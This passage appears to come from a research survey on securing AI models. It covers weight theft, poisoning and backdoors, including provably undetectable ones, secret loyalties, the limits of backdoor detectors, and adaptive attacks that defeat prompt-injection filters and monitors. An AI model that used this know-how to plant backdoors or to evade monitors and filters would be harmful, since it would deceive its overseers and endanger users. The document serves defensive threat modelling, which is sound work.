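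Computing costs are a small obstacle for a thief who wants a modest number of answers. At RAND's upper estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, $1 million would buy 200 billion tokens, or about 150 billion words. The thief would probably pay more per token than a large vendor does, but even a hundredth of that output is far more than a criminal group could read.

The cost of running the model matters more to someone who wants to use it heavily, and it may be rising because newer models often get better results by using more computing power on each answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers a scenario in which the computing power used for training levels off at about the amount used for GPT-5, while the amount used for answers grows 100-fold. Stealing the weights would then save relatively little, because the thief would still have to pay to run the model,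 which would be the largest cost.

The saving matters less to a group that wants help with only a few tasks, such as finding information about chemical or biological weapons. It could afford to spend heavily on each answer, and Ord points out that more models would then be good enough for its purpose. The scenario also assumes that developers spend the extra computing power after release. If they use it during training instead, the weights contain much of the benefit, so a thief gets it for free.

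Banerjee's short, informal post considers who would gain from a theft. Selling public access to a stolen model probably wouldn't be profitable, since the original vendor can run it more cheaply and could respond by releasing a better one. A government might pay more than $100 million for the weights, but Banerjee doubts they would be worth that much if openly available models are only a couple of months behind. In late 2026, the best openly available models were some months behind.

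Banerjee sees more value in an unreleased model, especially one that speeds up AI research. If a company had a model that made its researchers five times as productive, a country that was behind could steal it to catch up. The country would also need enough processors to run many copies, so this kind of theft mainly benefits states and large companies. A thief could instead publish the weights for ideological reasons. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to do this, because revealing the theft would harm its diplomatic relations.

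### Openly released weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download what a thief would otherwise have to steal. RAND's 2024 report excludes such models because securing particular copies no longer has any value. Publication normally exposes nothing else inside the company, so openly released models show what someone can do with weights alone.

The developer of a closed model can estimate how harmful a theft would be by fine-tuning the model for harmful uses and measuring how capable it becomes. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, its first openly available language models in years, before releasing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight release whose developer was known to have reported such a test beforehand. Such a test may still underestimate the danger, because people can later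 find better ways to use the same weights. The paper notes that a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning have raised models' abilities well above what was advertised.

Published weights can't be recalled, so releasing them is as irreversible as having them stolen. Ord's argument about running costs also applies to open models. If a model needs a lot of computing power per answer to perform well, it is less useful to most people and less worrying, except for misuse that needs only a few answers.

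### Reading the training data

A small part of a training set can be valuable without the rest. RAND's 2024 report mentions a rumour that GPT-4's training data was more than 10 TB. At the output limit in RAND's example, 400 KB an hour, copying 10 TB would take about 2,850 years. A 10 MB sample would take 25 hours and could contain more than 3,000 pages of text.

Internet text in training data often includes personal details, and a vendor may have promised licensors to keep their material safe. The most sensitive data may belong to customers who fine-tune models on their own records. Hackers reached the datasets of such customers at Fireworks AI.

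Training data also shows what a model was taught. The Foundation for American Innovation's *secret loyalties in government ai* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed. The comparison doesn't show how much the data helped apart from the weights, but an attacker could benefit from the same material. The vendor's examples of requests to refuse, for instance, might reveal which kinds of request it had overlooked.

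### Stealing design knowledge

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate of how much the design knowledge in an engineer's head can be worth. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. If a certain performance takes computing power C₀ today, then after t months it takes

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8).

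As methods improve, training an equally good model takes about 35 percent of the original computing power after one year and 12.5 percent after two. In principle, a company two years behind in its methods could steal the missing knowledge and train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need. The real reduction would be smaller, because many methods are public and the company would have discovered others itself.

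Stolen knowledge can also remain useful for longer than a stolen model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's comparisons between answers. Someone who stole this technique before its publication wouldn't have had a model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. An attacker can learn some of this knowledge from the weights, though Banerjee thinks they would learn little beyond the architecture. A model that the company had trained on its own internal documents would be an exception, because it might repeat their contents when prompted.

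Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to use it. An eightfold saving on Gemini Ultra's reported training cost would still leave about $25 million to pay. A thief without that money could sell the recipe to someone who can afford to use it.

The Chinese company DeepSeek shows that good methods can make competitive models much cheaper to build, though still expensive. Its V3 and R1 models were competitive with leading American ones on several tests, reportedly with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts estimated that it had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

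Techniques for improving a finished model, such as fine-tuning or better prompting, are often cheap and work on models that anyone can download. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say these techniques could let small teams or even individuals make public models more capable. A threat model for design secrets therefore shouldn't exclude small groups just because they can't afford to train a large model.

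### Changing a model

An attacker who changes a model in place doesn't need to move anything out, so limits on outbound data don't stop the attack. RAND's *Model Manipulation*, an entry in a guide to attacks on machine learning, rates the difficulty of tampering as moderate and the consequences as high. It lists suppliers, insiders and stolen credentials as routes to tampering, all of which can also lead to theft, along with tampering while engineers package a model for use.

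The simplest use of write access is sabotage, such as deleting weights or, as the ByteDance intern allegedly did, disrupting training. An attacker can also switch off the filters around the model without changing the model itself, so that the vendor's service answers requests it normally blocks, at the vendor's expense.

Quieter changes affect how the model behaves. Banerjee distinguishes three kinds:

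- **Ideological bias** makes the model favour one side across many subjects. It is relatively easy to detect because it shows up consistently.
- **A backdoor** makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears.
- **A secret loyalty** makes the model advance someone's interests whenever it sees an opportunity, without needing a specific trigger.

Attackers can plant any of these by editing the weights or by poisoning the training data. Outsiders can also poison training data, but an attacker with internal access can choose exactly which examples to change and can remove the evidence. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoor detection, assumes that an auditor has no training data, partly because an attacker may already have deleted the poisoned examples.

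A vendor can detect some tampering without understanding what it does. If the vendor records a cryptographic fingerprint of the finished weights and keeps it where the attacker can't change it, any later edit to the weights will change their fingerprint, which will no longer match the recorded one. This doesn't help against tampering during training, when the weights are supposed to change.

### Backdoors that are provably hard to detect

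*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect in any practical amount of time. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can tell any applicant which tiny changes, for instance to the last digits of the amount requested, will get the application approved. The bank can test the model on thousands of ordinary applications and find nothing wrong.

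Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered model from one the company trained honestly. They proved one main result for a detector that can only query the model and another for a detector that can inspect everything inside it.

The query-only result applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). It relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The altered model behaves differently from the original only when the input contains a valid hidden signature. Finding such an input without the key would mean forging a signature, which cryptographers assume is infeasible. Someone who has seen a few triggered inputs still can't make new ones. However, a detector with the weights might still be able to find the part of the model that checks signatures, since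 the result doesn't rule this out.

The second result holds even when the detector has the architecture, weights and training data. The attacker uses the normal training method on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from. Detecting this would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. But the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. Large language models are much more complicated, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the result extends to other popular training methods.

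The theorem therefore shows that, if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient detector can work on every model. Some backdoors in language models may still be detectable. The theorem also weakens guarantees about other attacks, because a classifier could look exactly like one that resists small changes to its inputs, yet the holder of the key could fool it on every input.

Goldwasser and colleagues also examined ways to make a backdoor harmless without detecting it:

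- **Verified training** has the trainer prove that the training ran correctly. The proof must cover the random numbers too, for example by having several parties generate them together. It takes much more work than training alone, and it is harder to use when the trainer also supplies the expertise.
- **Further training** might disrupt the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the signature kind can survive it.
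- **Adding random noise to inputs** can spoil the trigger, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it.

Verified training looks the most promising of these for an AI company that trains its own models. The company already has the expertise, so it mainly has to prevent any one insider from controlling both the training run and its record.

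Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who can only poison data cannot teach a model a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn, provided the defender has full access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The proof covers backdoors that the model learns entirely from labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without. The defender can reconstruct the rule by running the same training method that taught it to the model. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supported this.

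The attacker's exact permissions therefore matter. Kaneko's limit doesn't apply to someone who can edit the weights directly or control the random numbers in training, so it is compatible with the 2022 theorem. Kaneko's limit also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and getting those may be the hardest part in practice.

### What backdoor detectors can find

The US government's TrojAI programme spent several years testing ways to detect backdoors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. **Weight analysis** looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the defender has other models for comparison. **Trigger inversion** reconstructs the trigger from the model. It takes much more computing power but was arguably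 more successful, especially as the models grew.

Neither approach solved the problem. Detectors often did well on the kind of model their designers had prepared for but badly on others. Ordinary models also contained "natural trojans", accidental flaws that work like backdoors. For example, a model might learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. These flaws caused false alarms, and an attacker could exploit some of them without planting anything. Even after finding a backdoor, a team had no reliable way to remove it completely without harming the model's normal performance.

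One experiment tested backdoors that worked less reliably than those in the main competition. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rank a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Four teams' detectors had scored 1 on language models whose triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their scores varied widely, and the lowest was roughly 0.5. In a similar experiment with question-answering models, most detectors' scores dropped only slightly.

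Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result matters because an attacker who can send a trigger hundreds of times needs it to work only occasionally.

Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved "security crisis" because the number of possible text triggers is enormous and a trigger can be an idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. TrojAI also covered only models with up to about 7 billion parameters, so its results provide little direct evidence about the much larger models that leading companies want to protect.

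Later detectors have done better in some tests. A Microsoft scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 percent. The 36 detected models each had a backdoor that always produced the same output, which is probably easier to find.

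A scanner that looks for triggers can miss a model that was poisoned without one. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tried a publicly released scanner on 18 models biased on certain tasks by poisoned data, with no explicit trigger. The scanner flagged none of them, even though fragments of the biased content appeared in the text it extracted from all 18. Secret loyalties would probably pose a similar problem.

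Hughes and colleagues tested detection on roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender had the weights and knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but didn't know the trigger or whether the model had one. Three methods that used the model's internals to search for triggers found general-purpose ways to get around the model's safeguards, but never the right trigger. A simpler method, which tried about 24,000 candidates and ranked them by how often they caused the misbehaviour, identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well.

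The researchers gave the simple method an advantage that a real defender would lack by including the correct trigger among the candidates. A defender could plausibly try every one-token trigger, but 24,000 tokens make 576 million two-token phrases, and each would need testing on many prompts. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They suggest treating a model as suspicious if its safeguards are unusually easy to bypass, even if nobody can find a trigger.

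Defenders can also try to catch a backdoor while it is operating. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity had detected imminent misbehaviour almost perfectly in controlled tests, and some worked without being given the trigger. A vendor could run such a monitor on its serving machines, but an attacker who controlled those machines could turn it off.

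### Controlling the serving machines

An attacker who controls the serving machines can normally read users' conversations, since the processors have to decrypt them, as they do the weights. People ask models about their health, their companies' plans and unpublished code, so these conversations may be worth more to some attackers than the model itself.

Limits on outbound data do little to protect individual users. An output limit of 400 KB an hour would still let an attacker copy ten pages each from about 320 people every day. That is a tiny share of a mass-market service's users, but more than enough for a spy who is following one government official or one company.

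The serving machines also produce a huge number of answers, which a rival could use to train a model that imitates the original. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect partly for this reason. An attacker on these machines could collect answers to other people's questions without opening accounts or hitting query limits, though a cap on outgoing data would slow the collection.

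Besides replacing the model or stopping the service, the attacker could alter the answers a particular customer receives. If the customer uses the model as an agent that can edit files or send messages, an altered answer could cause harm on the customer's systems.

### Comparing the consequences

| Access | What it adds to ordinary queries | What the attacker still needs | After the vendor shuts the attacker out |
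|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Use without filters, bans or monitoring; removal of refusals; private study | Processors, serving software and engineers | The thief still has the model |
| Reading the training data | Personal, licensed and customer material; evidence of what the model learned | Very little, if a sample is enough | The thief keeps any copies |
| Learning the design and training methods | Cheaper or better models, possibly for several generations | Computing power, data and talent; much less for techniques that improve finished models | The knowledge lasts until others discover it |
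| Changing the weights or training data | Bias, backdoors, secret loyalties or sabotage | For a backdoor, a way to send the trigger | The change remains until the vendor finds it or restores a clean version |
| Switching off safeguards | Misuse of the vendor's own service | A way to query the model | The vendor can turn them back on |
| Controlling the serving machines | Users' conversations, altered answers, outages | Continued access | The spying stops, but the attacker keeps what they copied |
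| Downloading openly released weights | The same as copying the weights, without a theft | The same as for a stolen copy | The developer can't withdraw the weights |

RAND's study covers only theft, while the draft SL5 standard also covers tampering and outages. The draft standard protects research, software, inputs and outputs as well as weights. But it excludes public services, so neither document sets a standard for protecting customers' conversations on those services.

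## How much knowledge to grant the attacker when testing a defence

An attacker who copies a model's weights, reads a filter's code or hears from a former employee how a detector works can use that knowledge against the remaining defences. Engineers who test those defences therefore have to decide how much knowledge to assume the attacker has. They may approve a defence that fails after the first leak if they assume too little, or reject one that would have stopped nearly all real attackers if they assume too much.

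Cryptographers have long assumed that the attacker knows everything except one small secret. Most researchers who test machine-learning defences against deliberate attack now say they do the same. Critics reply that almost no attackers know that much.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The telegraph had greatly increased the number of messages armies had to protect, and they needed ciphers for use in the field, where the enemy might capture a codebook. Kerckhoffs's second rule was that a cipher's design should not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key, a short setting shared by the sender and receiver, had to stay secret. The sender and receiver had to be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they liked.

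The American mathematician Claude Shannon later stated the principle as "the enemy knows the system". A former official of the US National Security Agency's computer security centre told the computer scientist Steven Bellovin that the standard assumption there was that the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin.

Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. A cipher machine's design is hard to keep secret because many people develop, build and use the machine, and after a leak the army has to invent and distribute a new one. A key is easier to keep secret because few people need it, and the army can change it quickly. Kerckhoffs didn't ask anyone to publish their designs, and governments still keep some of their own ciphers secret as an extra layer of protection.

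### What could serve as a model's key

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* applies the principle to machine learning. Under its guidelines, a defender may keep a small amount of information secret if that information has two properties. The defender must be able to replace it easily after a leak, and someone who only sends queries must not be able to work it out. Most of what an AI company keeps secret fails at least one of these tests:

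| Secret | Easy to replace? | Safe from someone who only sends queries? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | No, the company would have to train a new model | Only partly |
| Weights | No, for the same reason | Only partly |
| How a filter or detector works | Sometimes, but a new design takes time | Only partly, since attackers can see what it blocks |
| Random numbers drawn afresh for each query | Yes, automatically | Yes, if the defence uses them well |
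| The key that encrypts the stored weights | Yes | Yes |

Some researchers have treated the weights as the key. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines a "translucent-box" attacker who knows the whole training process and can train similar models, but doesn't have the target's exact parameters. The paper describes this as consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle. However, a large model's weights are an enormous key, stored on many machines, and replacing them can cost tens of millions of dollars. A little further training would change the weights cheaply, but attacks developed on one model can also work on a similar one, so the old attacks might still work.

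Others have built separate keys into their defences. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed an image classifier with a secret block. They assumed an attacker who knows the architecture and training data and can see the classifier's outputs, but can't access the block or its key. They deliberately excluded white-box attackers. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), a key determines how the system alters each image before the model processes it. Replacing that key means retraining the model, which is reasonable for a small classifier but very expensive for a leading language model.

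*Sitatapatra* (2019) puts different keys into different copies of a network, so that an attack developed on one copy doesn't work on the others. Someone who can query a protected copy can still develop attacks against that copy. According to the paper, giving each device its own key would be impractical for cheap mass-market devices.

None of these keys would give much protection against an intruder on the serving machines. A serving machine needs the key to process each input, so an intruder who can read the weights from its memory can probably read the key there too.

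The analogy with ciphers works better for theft, where the weights are the message and the encryption key is a key in Kerckhoffs's sense. Limits on outgoing data still work when the attacker knows them, because copying the weights out takes just as long. Periodically rearranging the weights is not a defence of this kind, since an attacker who knows about it can largely undo the change.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

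Machine-learning researchers learned to distrust hidden defences mainly from work on image classifiers. An attacker can use a classifier's gradient to find small changes to a picture that make the classifier mislabel it. A defence may therefore appear to work either because it made the classifier more reliable or because it made the gradient less useful to the attacker while leaving the classifier just as easy to fool.

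In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference for 2018. Each paper argued that its defence withstood white-box attackers. The researchers left out two defences with mathematical proofs and one presented as secure only against black-box attackers.

Seven of the nine defences relied on spoiled gradients. Some used steps that have no useful gradient, some added randomness that changed the gradient at every attempt, and some chained so many calculations together that the gradient vanished or grew out of control. The researchers got around all three obstacles. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly, while staying within the limits the original papers had set for the attacker.

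One defence randomly resized and padded each picture, and its designers' strongest attack left the classifier 32.8 percent accurate. They dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner carried one out, and accuracy fell to zero. With another defence, accuracy fell from 46 to 9 percent. With a third, used alongside adversarial training (training the classifier on deliberately misleading pictures), it fell from 80 to 30 percent. Adversarial training alone achieves roughly 50 percent, so adding the third defence had made the classifier weaker.

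The remaining two defences, both forms of adversarial training, performed as their designers claimed. The claims were modest, since the two classifiers were only 47 and 15 percent accurate under attack. Still, the results show that a defence can pass a test against an attacker with full knowledge of it if its designers don't overstate its robustness.

The designers of the seven broken defences had already granted the attacker full access in their threat models, but they hadn't tested against an *adaptive attacker*, one who knows how a defence works and designs the attack against it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which Carlini, Athalye and others published the following year, centres evaluation on such attacks. Running existing attacks with their usual settings isn't enough, because researchers tuned those attacks against older defences. According to the guidelines, there is also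 no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, except as a bare minimum.

Random testing is no substitute for testing against an attacker who looks for failures on purpose. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding the failure.

The reason for granting full knowledge can be written in one line. Let W be the success rate of the best attack available to someone with a given amount of knowledge. A person who knows more can always ignore the extra information, so

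W(queries only) ≤ W(queries and design) ≤ W(everything).

A low W(everything) means the defence is safe against all three attackers, whereas a low W(queries only) doesn't show that it is safe against the other two. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box tests became the most common kind because they allow the strongest attacks and so measure a defence most accurately.

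Testers never observe W itself, though, only the best attack they managed to devise, which may be much worse than the best one possible. One warning sign is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box attack on the same defence, which means the testers didn't make full use of what they knew.

### Adaptive attacks on language models

Work on language models repeated many of the same mistakes. Developers often used fixed lists of old attacks to test their defences against jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its maker's rules, and prompt injections, in which an outsider plants instructions in text that the model reads.

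Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 such defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For each defence, they chose the attack that seemed most likely to work: following gradients, training another language model to write attacks, running an automated search that kept improving its best attempts, or holding a public contest with more than 500 participants. They allowed plenty of computing power because they did not consider a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary AI processors could break it in a day.

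| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of the automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95 percent or more |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96 to 100 percent |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90 percent for three, 71 percent for PIGuard |
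| Checks the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed every time; MELON 76 to 95 percent |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The rate against MetaSecAlign, for example, rose from 2 percent on a fixed set of attacks to 96 percent. The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own test procedure and the procedures differed.

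The tests of MELON come closest to measuring how much secrecy helps a defence. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one that the attacker isn't supposed to know. If the model takes the same actions anyway, planted text must have caused them. The automated search succeeded 76 percent of the time without any information about this design, and 95 percent of the time once it had the paper and the code. The defence therefore stopped 24 percent of attacks while its design was secret and 5 percent afterwards, so most of its limited protection came from secrecy.

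The attackers seldom needed the weights. Gradient attacks on language models are still unreliable, and Nasr and colleagues generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Some of the automated attacks received help that a product might withhold, such as a filter's confidence score. The human contestants had only limited information and still beat every defence in the contest. On a selected subset of tasks, the contestants succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time. That comparison favours the humans because their result pools the efforts of hundreds of people.

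The design of an AI company's filter or monitor is a sensitive secret, and like a model's architecture, it is small enough to memorise. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence in the system. They still see some value in filters that fail such a test, because these filters can block unsophisticated attackers.

### Tests that alter the model

A tester with internal access can change the model as well as study it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposed this as a way to estimate the worst that a model could do. Testers can't try every input, since there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. The approach borrows from structural engineers, who design buildings to carry several times the expected load. If a model stays safe when someone tampers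 with its weights or internal activity, it will probably stay safe when someone attacks it only through prompts.

Researchers started with an openly available 8-billion-parameter model from Meta and used eight methods to make it unlearn hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method and added one model released by another group, for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the lost knowledge with 11 attacks. Five changed only the model's input, and the other six tampered with its internal activity or weights.

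The original model scored 70 percent on a multiple-choice test of dangerous biology. After the most successful unlearning method, it scored 26 percent, about the same as guessing. The best input attack raised the score to 28 percent, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66 percent. The model had retained nearly all the knowledge, but the input attacks couldn't recover it.

Every method that left the model generally useful failed in a similar way within 16 steps of further training. One method withstood the training, with a worst score of 36 percent, but it damaged the model so badly that the model struggled to write fluently.

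These results apply directly to stolen or openly released weights. Che and colleagues tested whether they are also informative about models that outsiders can only query, by comparing fine-tuning attacks with input attacks on all 65 models. On 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five input attacks. They then tried an attack that the UK's AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

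A tampering test is therefore a good cautious estimate but not a guaranteed limit. The 65 models provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, because they all come from one base model and most come from successive versions of eight methods. The researchers say that other models may behave differently. Tampering results modestly improved predictions of the worst input attack. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

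A cautious estimate can also be far too high for a particular attacker. None of the five input attacks recovered more than two percentage points from that model, but a company that keeps its weights secure and looks only at the 66 percent would conclude that its unlearning was nearly worthless.

### The case that such attackers are rare

Critics of full-knowledge testing have argued since at least 2018 that it studies the wrong attackers. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that more than fifty papers on defending image classifiers used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only very slightly. The researchers looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make unnoticeable changes, but found no compelling example.

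Gilmer and colleagues call the standard rules for testing defences "toy games" with no relation to any specific security concern. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any weather.

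Their complaint is more about the attacker's permitted actions than the attacker's knowledge. The standard rules allow the attacker extensive knowledge but restrict what the attacker can do with it, so a test can reveal every weight and still leave out the attack that a real person would choose. The inequality above holds only if all the attackers can take the same actions.

Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker or the defender moves first. A defender who can retrain after seeing an attack, as spam filter operators can, has a large advantage over one who must prepare for every future attack. A vendor can likewise update the filters on its own service, but it can't update a stolen copy, so a thief always moves last.

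Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. A security company then gave them data from its phishing detector, which had been unsure about some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of those pages differed from anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small part of the rest and found decades-old tricks.

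A 2021 contest challenged teams to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their expertise, so counting queries misses much of the effort behind an attack. Yet of the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four top security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any monetary cost and none counted human effort.

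Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that companies should weigh the cost of a defence against the likelihood of the attack. They see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case about systems that detect network intrusions. It argues that real attackers can't see such a system's gradients, that outsiders aren't meant to query it, and that most defences against gradient attacks cost a lot for little benefit.

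The phishing evidence excludes the most successful attacks, because the 9,000 pages were ones that the detector classified with low confidence, and a really good attack would have been classified as harmless with high confidence. An attacker with a stolen model could also compute gradients on a private machine, and the victim would see only the finished input. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work, their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)."

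*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI, between April and July 2023, about the access their companies give to outsiders. It compared their answers with the assumptions behind research on six well-studied kinds of attack. All six were possible in at least some real cases, but the research often assumed that attackers had more access than companies give them.

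| Question | What practitioners reported | What research tends to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see the model itself? | 7.7 percent said it was public | White-box attackers can |
| Can outsiders carry out a white-box attack on the model's inputs? | 4.1 percent | Yes |
| The same attack without seeing the model? | 34.6 percent | Yes, for black-box attacks |
| How many queries can outsiders send? | None for 36.5 percent, under 100 for about 16 percent, unlimited for about 16 percent | Often 100 to 1,000 for black-box attacks, a range that only 4.8 percent reported |
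| Can outsiders reach the training data? | 6.6 percent said it was public | Poisoning attacks usually alter 10 to 30 percent of it |

The most common arrangement, reported by 32.8 percent of respondents, let outsiders send inputs and see outputs but nothing else. Another 25.1 percent gave outsiders no access to the data, the model or its outputs. Outsiders may still be able to influence a system indirectly, since 48.1 percent of respondents fine-tuned models that someone else had made.

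These percentages come from a mixed group. About a third of respondents worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, many skipped some questions, and the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and social media. More importantly for internal attackers, the figures describe access that companies grant on purpose, so they leave out access gained without permission. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real exposure may be larger, since they cover only public access.

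### Why secrecy is a weak assumption

Supporters of full-knowledge testing accept that most attackers know little, but doubt that this will last. Complete weights have leaked from Meta and Mistral, and an intruder read OpenAI employees' discussions of model design. Attackers can also learn some internals through queries alone. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models this way for under $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make this harder.

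If the design of a defence has a 10 percent chance of leaking each year, it has about a 41 percent chance of leaking within five years. A leak, which the company might not know about, would invalidate a test that assumed the design was secret, but not one that assumed the attacker had full knowledge of it.

For this reason, the assumption of full knowledge doesn't go out of date, and supporters say that the bound it gives doesn't either. But a better attack can still overturn a result measured under that assumption. The nine defences of 2018 came with white-box results, and stronger attacks later overturned seven of them. A measured success rate of 5 percent means that the best attack so far works 5 percent of the time, and a better one may appear. Only a proof avoids this problem, and it covers only the attacks that its assumptions describe.

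Apruzzese and colleagues are right that attackers prefer the easiest method that works, but this justifies discounting a difficult attack only while it stays difficult. In the 2025 tests, language models wrote many of the successful attacks. An attack that once took an expert weeks may soon take a much less skilled person an afternoon.

### Strength and likelihood

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The first is whether a defence survives an attacker with full knowledge, which testers can investigate in a laboratory. The second is whether an attacker is likely to have that knowledge, which depends on staff, security and motives. Neither answer implies the other. A defence may be weak even if few outsiders see the weights, as Grosse and colleagues found, and an attack may be unlikely even though Nasr and colleagues carried it out.

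The two answers can be combined in a simple formula. Let s₀ be the attack's success rate without inside knowledge, s₁ its success rate with it, and p the probability that the attacker has it. The overall success rate is then

R = s₀ + p(s₁ − s₀).

Attacks on MELON succeeded 76 percent of the time without full knowledge of the defence and 95 percent of the time with it, so the defence is weak however likely a fully informed attacker is. In the unlearning experiment, by contrast, the model scored 28 percent after the best input attack and 66 percent after the best tampering attack, so the risk depends mostly on whether an attacker gets the weights. A company may therefore reduce the risk more by spending money on guarding the weights than on better unlearning.

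An average like R suits attacks that happen many times, such as spam, better than a theft that needs to succeed only once. If p is 5 percent, the company will probably suffer no theft, but if one happens, the thief can keep working on the copy for as long as they like.

The value of p also depends on who the attacker is. Most of the evidence that full knowledge is rare concerns outsiders, such as phishing gangs and members of the public. For anyone who has worked on a filter, p is close to 1 for the filter's design, even if it is low for the weights.

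Insiders, however, have their own version of knocking over the stop sign. An intruder who controls the serving machines has no reason to compute a clever input that gets past a filter, because they can switch the filter off. Detailed white-box tests of the filter matter most for people who have learned about the system but can't change it. The following assumptions seem reasonable for four kinds of attacker:

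| Attacker | Knowledge to assume | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who sends queries | Anything published, and whatever the answers reveal | Adaptive attacks through the product |
| Current or former employee without the weights | The design of the model, filters and monitors | The same attacks, by testers who have the internal documents |
| Thief with a copy of the weights | Everything in the model | Which harmful abilities return after fine-tuning, and whether attacks developed on the copy get past the live filters |
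| Intruder who controls the serving machines | Everything, including keys held in memory | Whether anyone notices when the filters stop working |

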